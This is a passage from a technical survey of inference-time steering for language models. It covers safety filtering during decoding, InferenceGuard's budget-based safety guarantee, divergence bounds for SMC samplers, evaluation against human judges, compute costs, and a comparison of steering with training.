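Under an exponential tilt, the safety score changes token probabilities even when every option is safe. If two tokens have predicted safety $V$ of 0.95 and 0.90, multiplying their probabilities by $e^{10V}$ needlessly changes their relative odds by a factor of 1.65. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues replace the tilt with a filter. The sampler draws candidate tokens from the base model and keeps the first whose predicted chance of a safe final reply is at least $c$. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the highest prediction. With $c = 0.5$, the filter would accept both tokens in the example and leave their relative odds unchanged.

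With exact predictions, the filter never makes the output less safe on average. Einbinder and colleagues also limit how often it interferes with a reply that would have been safe anyway. For a prompt on which a share $p$ of the base model's replies are safe, that happens to at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

of the safe replies. If 90% are safe, the limit is 4.8% for $c = 0.3$ and 11% for $c = 0.5$. The proof follows the odds of an unsafe ending, $(1-V)/V$, as the text grows. Among replies that end safely, these odds behave like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, which has at most a $1/k$ chance of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value.

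This argument doesn't hold for learned predictions, so the practical version chooses $c$ by testing it on held-out safe replies. In experiments, the rate of needless interventions stayed close to the chosen target.

The next table compares the filter with controlled decoding, which uses the same predictions to tilt the model's probabilities. It shows the percentage of replies judged harmless. The noise is random error with twice the predictions' usual spread.

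| Dataset | Base model | Filter | Tilt | Filter with noise | Tilt with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 93.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 93.5 | 79.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86 | 92.5 | 88.5 | 89.5 | 87.0 |

The filter did better in all these runs, and in theory it should tolerate noise well, because a prediction changes the outcome only if it crosses the threshold. But the runs used loose targets, which allowed needless interventions in 45% to 85% of safe replies, and the tilt was at its weakest setting. In tests across many settings, the filter's clearest advantage was that its replies stayed closer to the base model's. Its balance of safety and helpfulness was similar to the other methods', and sometimes better.

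### What "almost surely safe" means

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) claims that its steering method, InferenceGuard, produces safe replies "almost surely", which in mathematics means with probability one. InferenceGuard gives each reply a safety budget of 10. A learned cost model scores harmful text as it appears, and the system subtracts those scores from the budget. A reply that uses up its budget gets an infinite penalty, which no amount of helpfulness can offset.

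By the theorem, if the best policy under this penalty has a finite expected cost, its replies stay within budget with probability one, because any chance of going over budget would make that cost infinite. So the theorem assumes that a policy within budget exists and that the system has found the best one.

InferenceGuard approximates it with a large finite penalty and a beam search that extends 128 candidates by 32 tokens at a time and keeps the best quarter. A small network, the critic, predicts whether each candidate will finish within budget. If every candidate in a batch fails, the search tries once more with different tokens, then continues even if they fail too.

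Ji and colleagues tested it on Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and on the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. They also ran best-of-200 both with five times the cost subtracted from the reward and with the budget rule.

| Method | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: average cost | Alpaca: within budget | Beaver: reward | Beaver: average cost | Beaver: within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9% |
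| Best of 200, weighted sum | 5.25 | −0.72 | 54.2% | 6.61 | −3.62 | 85.8% |
| Best of 200, budget rule | 7.51 | 0.67 | 60.1% | 9.01 | −2.98 | 97.8% |
| ARGS, cost model only | 0.19 | −2.21 | 81.6% | 0.01 | −3.27 | 98.4% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% |

The two best-of-200 rows directly compare a weighted sum with a threshold. The weighted sum reached a lower average cost, but more of its replies went over budget and its rewards were lower. Under the sum, safe replies still scored higher for being even safer, while under the budget rule, safety made no difference once a reply was within the limit.

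InferenceGuard improved on both, but 9% of its Alpaca replies still exceeded the budget, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold for the practical system. Beaver's 100% was measured on a finite test set, for a model that already stayed within budget three times in four. The search is also slow, taking 71 seconds per reply for Alpaca, compared with 1.1 seconds without steering.

Even a perfect search would guarantee only that the total cost assigned by the cost model stays within the budget. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train the critic, guide the search and grade the results, so if it fails to detect a kind of harm, all three stages miss it and the reply counts as safe. Low-cost replies can also be poor. In the ARGS row, steering by cost alone kept 98.4% of Beaver's replies within budget, but their reward was close to zero, and the published samples of this method are barely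 coherent.

A hard limit on a learned cost is therefore still a soft constraint on harm. It prevents a high helpfulness score from outweighing harm that the cost model detects, but a harmful response can still get through if the model misses the harm.

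## Measuring the result and its cost

InferenceGuard kept all of Beaver's replies within budget, but only according to the cost model that had guided the search. When no exact check exists, a figure like that does not separate three questions that each need their own test: whether the sampler reached its target distribution, whether the target reflects what people want, and whether the improvement was worth the computation.

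### Two ways to miss the target

Let $q$ be the distribution of the steered system's answers. Its KL divergence from the target can run in either direction:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p(y \mid x)\,\phi(x,y)}\right] + \log Z_\beta(x)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\beta}\!\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\phi(x,y)}{q(y)}\right] - \log Z_\beta(x)$$

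The first divergence penalises answers the sampler gives too often, and the second penalises answers it leaves out. Suppose a sampler matches the four-answer target at β = 1, except that it never returns D. The first divergence is 0.75, only a little better than the unsteered model's 0.84. The second is infinite, because the target gives D a probability of 53%.

Zhao and colleagues measured the divergence in both directions for small models steered one token at a time and for models trained towards the same targets. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, minimises the first divergence, and DPG, another training method, minimises the second. Each cell gives the first divergence, then the second.

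| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling a gap in a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered, contrastive scores | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Steered, SIXO scores | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
| Trained with PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| Trained with DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |

On gap-filling, PPO beat both steering methods in the first direction but lost to both in the second, probably because it dropped many of the fillings that the target allows. The first number alone would not have shown this weakness.

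### Bounding the distance from both sides

These formulas depend on the normalising sum $Z_\beta$, which nobody can compute directly for a real model. They also depend on $q(y)$. A token-by-token sampler can calculate it by multiplying its own token probabilities, but SMC can't, because an enormous number of different sets of particles can produce the same answer.

SMC does produce an unbiased estimate of $Z_\beta$, but the estimate's logarithm is too low on average, because the logarithm shrinks overestimates more than it shrinks underestimates. Averaging the logarithm over many runs therefore gives a lower bound on $\log Z_\beta$. Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound:

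1. Obtain one exact sample from the target.
2. Run SMC again with that sample as one of the $K$ particles. At every resampling step, reserve one place for it and fill the other places as usual.
3. Take the logarithm of the new estimate. On average, it is too high.

The gap between the two bounds is at least the sum of the KL divergences, one in each direction, between SMC's output and the target. If the gap is small, both divergences are small, so the sampler is close to its target.

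Without resampling, SMC is soft best-of-n, so the four-answer example shows how the bounds behave. At β = 1, the true value of $\log Z_\beta$ is 1.64.

| Drafts | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.71 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 2.37 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 1.61 | 1.66 | 0.05 |

The exact sample is hard to get. Rejection sampling can supply one when steering is mild. For gap-filling, Zhao and colleagues had the base model write 25 tokens and treated the last 10 as given, which makes the first 15 an exact sample of what could precede them. With a reward model and strong steering, there is usually no practical way to get an exact sample, so only the lower bound is available.

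A lower bound alone can mislead. In the four-answer example, 60% of runs with ten drafts contain no D, and those runs estimate $Z_\beta$ at about 2.6 on average, when its true value is 5.15. Several runs can agree closely because they all missed the same answer.

Golowich and colleagues avoided this problem in their two-prompt test, which provides unlimited exact samples. They computed the average log-probability of SMC's texts under each prompt, did the same for exact samples, and added up the differences. A large total proves that the sampler is off target, but a small one shows only that the two sets of texts agree on these averages.

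### Is a closer sampler a better one?

Loula and colleagues tested this with programmed checks. They ran each sampler 100 times on one representative problem from each of their four tasks and estimated $\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, g)$, where $g$ is the target. The unknown $\log Z$ is the same for every sampler on a given problem, so the sampler with the highest estimate is closest to the target. Samplers that corrected for masking's distortion came significantly closer than one that didn't. Resampling brought them closer still in goal inference and data science, where it also raised accuracy.

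Their results only loosely support their conclusion that better sampling drives better performance. For molecules, resampling raised the quality score from 0.40 to 0.58 without bringing the output significantly closer to the target. In goal inference, correcting the distortion brought the output closer to the target without raising accuracy. They measured distance on only one problem per task but accuracy on all of them, so the mismatch may just reflect an unusual problem.

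Their second test is more convincing. They grouped answers with the same meaning, added up the weights in each group, and compared the totals with the answers' scores. With only a grammar to guide the sampler, the correlation was 0.14 for goal inference and 0.22 for molecules. With all the checks and resampling, it rose to 0.79 and 0.83, so the answers given more weight tended to score higher. Some of the correlation for goal inference was built in, because the check for that task simulates the correct plan.

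Golowich and colleagues tested one process reward model on ten problems from MATH500. They made its scores sharper or flatter and measured how far each version's implied distribution over prefixes was from the correct one. Versions with larger errors in this distribution often had higher answer accuracy, even when the researchers graded a randomly chosen particle instead of the best one.

Their explanation for this is that a sharper scorer is better at removing wrong partial solutions but also nearly rules out some correct ones, which their measure of error, the χ² divergence, penalises severely. A bad target can't be the cause, because the target in their analysis was the base model's solutions with the right answer, so an exact sampler would have scored 100%.

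Suppose a problem has ten correct solutions that are equally likely under the target. One sampler spreads 80% of its probability evenly over them and puts the other 20% on wrong solutions. Another puts 99.1% on a single correct solution and 0.1% on each of the other nine.

| | First sampler | Second sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 100% |
| χ² divergence, as Golowich and colleagues measure it | 0.25 | 89 |
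| KL divergence, as Loula and colleagues measure it | infinite | 2.2 |

The two measures rank the samplers in opposite orders. The findings may not conflict, because one study penalised output that the target rules out and the other penalised correct routes that the scorer neglected. The experiments also differed, since Loula and colleagues changed the sampler and kept the checks fixed, while Golowich and colleagues changed the scorer and kept the sampler fixed. Outside their controlled task, Golowich and colleagues measured the scorer's error on prefixes but not the distance of the final output from the target. In the controlled task they measured both, and a worse scorer led to worse sampling.

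Both results are limited evidence, because one study tested one representative problem per task and the other tested ten problems with one scorer. Neither study used a reward model trained on human preferences.

Distance from the target is still useful for finding out what went wrong. An engineer who dislikes the steered answers can pick a strength mild enough for rejection sampling, draw exact samples, and have people compare them with the sampler's output. If the exact samples are just as bad, the problem is the reward model or the strength, and more particles won't help. If they are clearly better, the sampler needs to be improved.

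### Testing the target against people

Testing whether the target reflects what people want requires a held-out judge. A second reward model is the fastest option, preferably one trained on different comparisons. Before relying on any judge, evaluators should check how well it agrees with people on this kind of answer.

Judges vary a lot in how well they agree with people. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) had people rank answers to instructions with five constraints, such as a persuasive tone or exactly three sentences. The answers satisfied between one and all five constraints. They compared several judges' rankings with the human ones using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

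| Judge | Agreement with people | Time |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checking each constraint | 0.75 | 37.1 s |
| Reward model checking each constraint, 7B | 0.61 | 0.3 s |
| Bradley-Terry reward model, 7B | 0.49 | 0.4 s |

The slow judge takes too long to run inside a sampler, but it can practically grade a few hundred finished answers. The ratings of the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which most steering methods use, matched human judgments least closely.

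Human judges should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which system wrote which. A language model judge should see each pair in both orders, in case it favours the first position. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about 10 percentage points, so 55 wins are compatible with no difference between the systems. With 400 comparisons, the margin is about 5 points.

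Length needs separate treatment, because judges and reward models can share a preference for long answers. One method fits

$$P(\text{steered answer wins}) = \sigma(a + b\,\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is how many more tokens the steered answer has. The fitted $\sigma(a)$ is the win rate to expect at equal length. If steered answers win 60% of comparisons, are typically 100 tokens longer, and $b$ is 0.004, then $\sigma(a)$ is about 50% and length accounts for the whole advantage. Sometimes the extra length is what made the answer better, so both win rates belong in the results.

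Measuring diversity requires several answers to the same prompt. An evaluator can count how many differ in substance, or measure how much wording they share. For SMC, each answer has to come from a separate run, because particles in one run often share the same opening. Steering doesn't have to reduce diversity. In the molecule task, Loula and colleagues found that resampling improved both diversity and quality.

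All of these measurements should cover a range of steering strengths, including zero. A comparison at one setting may show only that one method steers harder than the other. Plotting the independent judge's score against KL divergence from the base model shows which method improves the score more for the same change, and plotting it against computation shows which improves it more for the same amount of computation. The evaluator should choose the final setting on one set of prompts and report results on another.

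### Counting the cost

For a 500-token answer, token-by-token steering with 20 candidates per token makes 10,000 reward calls. SMC with 16 particles, scored every 50 tokens, makes 160, and best-of-16 makes 16.

These counts exaggerate the difference in computation because calls vary in size. A left-to-right reward model like Deng and Raffel's caches its computation for the prefix. The last two columns show how many answer tokens the reward model processes without and with caching, excluding the prompt.

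| Method | Reward calls | Tokens the base model writes | Reward tokens, no storage | Reward tokens, with storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token, 20 candidates | 10,000 | 500 | 2.5 million | 10,000 |
| SMC, 16 particles | 160 | 8,000 | 44,000 | 8,000 |
| Best of 16 | 16 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

With storage, token-by-token steering uses the least computation overall if the two models are the same size. It can still be the slowest method, because the base model has to wait for the reward model 500 times, compared with ten times in SMC and once in best-of-16. If each wait takes 30 milliseconds, the waits add 15 seconds to token-by-token steering, 0.3 seconds to SMC and 0.03 seconds to best-of-16.

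Programmed checks cause delays too. Loula and colleagues measured an average of 0.3 milliseconds per token for the molecule validator and 31 milliseconds for the SQL check. At that rate, the SQL check would add about 15 seconds to a 500-token answer.

Users notice the wait for the first word as well as the total time. Token-by-token steering can display each token as soon as the sampler draws it. Best-of-n can't display anything until every draft is complete, and SMC can safely show only the opening that all surviving particles share.

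Steering with a reward model also takes more memory. A reward model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision. Each particle also needs its own stored activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, these total roughly 1 gigabyte for 16 particles of 500 tokens each.

Scoring takes more computation when the reward model and the base model use different tokenisers, because the system has to convert each prefix back to text and split it again. A prefix that stops in the middle of a word may split differently once the word is complete, so some of the stored computation can't be reused. Scoring at the ends of sentences mostly avoids this problem, and scoring finished answers removes it. A scorer that rates every possible next token in one pass needs the same vocabulary as the base model.

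Whether extra particles are worth their cost depends on the task. Loula and colleagues varied the number with models of 8 billion parameters:

| Task | 5 particles | 10 particles | 50 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Molecules | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Data-science code | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| SQL | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Adding 45 particles did not improve results on SQL. A fair test also compares steering with simpler alternatives on the same budget, such as best-of-n or a larger base model without steering. On SQL, a steered model with one billion parameters scored 0.35, while an unsteered one with eight billion scored 0.53.

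### Steering or training

Steering adds computation to every request, whereas most of the computation for training happens once. *GrammarRL* compares the two for outputs that have to follow a grammar. It trains a small set of added weights without any labelled answers. The model generates several grammatical outputs for each input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each output on how probable it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Training then makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. The second score is needed because the first alone tends to favour generic text.

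The trained model generates one answer, taking the most probable legal token at each step. The alternatives in the table used the untrained model to generate about ten times as much text. The tasks were translating English into written sign-language glosses, classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in news text. All of them used a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Higher scores are better.

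| Method | Glosses | Abstracts | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten samples, keep the one that best reconstructs the input | 0.346 | 0.430 | 0.488 |
| The same, corrected for masking's distortion | 0.302 | 0.442 | 0.511 |
| SMC with task-specific checks | 0.236 | – | 0.578 |
| GrammarRL, default setting | 0.554 | 0.400 | 0.577 |
| GrammarRL, best setting for each task | 0.559 | 0.415 | 0.621 |

Training won easily on glosses and lost on abstracts. On names, it only tied with SMC at the default setting and won clearly with a setting chosen on the test data, which the paper acknowledges makes the result slightly optimistic. SMC's score on glosses was worse than plain masking's 0.339, so the hand-written checks for that task evidently steered the sampler toward worse glosses. Better checks might have narrowed training's lead on glosses.

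The comparison with samplers covers only the smallest model. For the model with eight billion parameters, training raised the score on names from 0.752 to 0.787, but beam search on the untrained model reached 0.857.

The tenfold saving leaves out the computation used for training, which has to be repeated whenever the grammar changes. If training takes as much computation as 90,000 single answers, and steering takes ten times as much as one answer, training uses less computation in total after 10,000 requests. A company that fills in the same form millions of times should therefore probably train, but a service that lets each customer define a new format can't train for every one.

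Ren and colleagues trained models on instructions with up to five constraints, both hard and soft. Code checks each hard constraint and returns 0 or 1, and a reward model estimates the probability that the answer meets each soft one. The reward is the average of these scores. To train the reward model without human labels, they treated an answer written with a constraint in the prompt as meeting that constraint and an answer written without it as failing it.

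On IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, training raised the share of prompts with every instruction satisfied from 73.9% to 78.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.7% to 71.7% for a reasoning model of the same size. When the reward model judged the hard constraints too, the reasoning model gained 5.8 points instead of 10, so exact checks are worth keeping during training too. These tests compared the method with other forms of training, so they don't show whether steering would have done better.

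Training can also affect requests that have nothing to do with the constraints. One of the eight models fell from 7.6 to 7.1 on a writing benchmark, and Ren and colleagues report declines on some tests of general ability. Steering affects only the requests that use it. It is the better choice when preferences differ between users, when there are few requests, or when the reward model is new and developers are still finding its flaws. It may be the only choice when the weights are unavailable, though most methods other than best-of-n still need token probabilities or the ability to continue a prefix. Training is better for a stable objective with many requests or a tight limit on response time, if developers have first tested the reward model thoroughly.

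Training and inference-time steering can also be combined. *GrammarRL* suggests using a trained model to propose tokens for SMC, which should then need fewer particles. After training, Qwen2.5-7B still broke at least one checkable instruction on about a fifth of the IFEval prompts. A verifier at inference time could catch those failures and trigger another draft.
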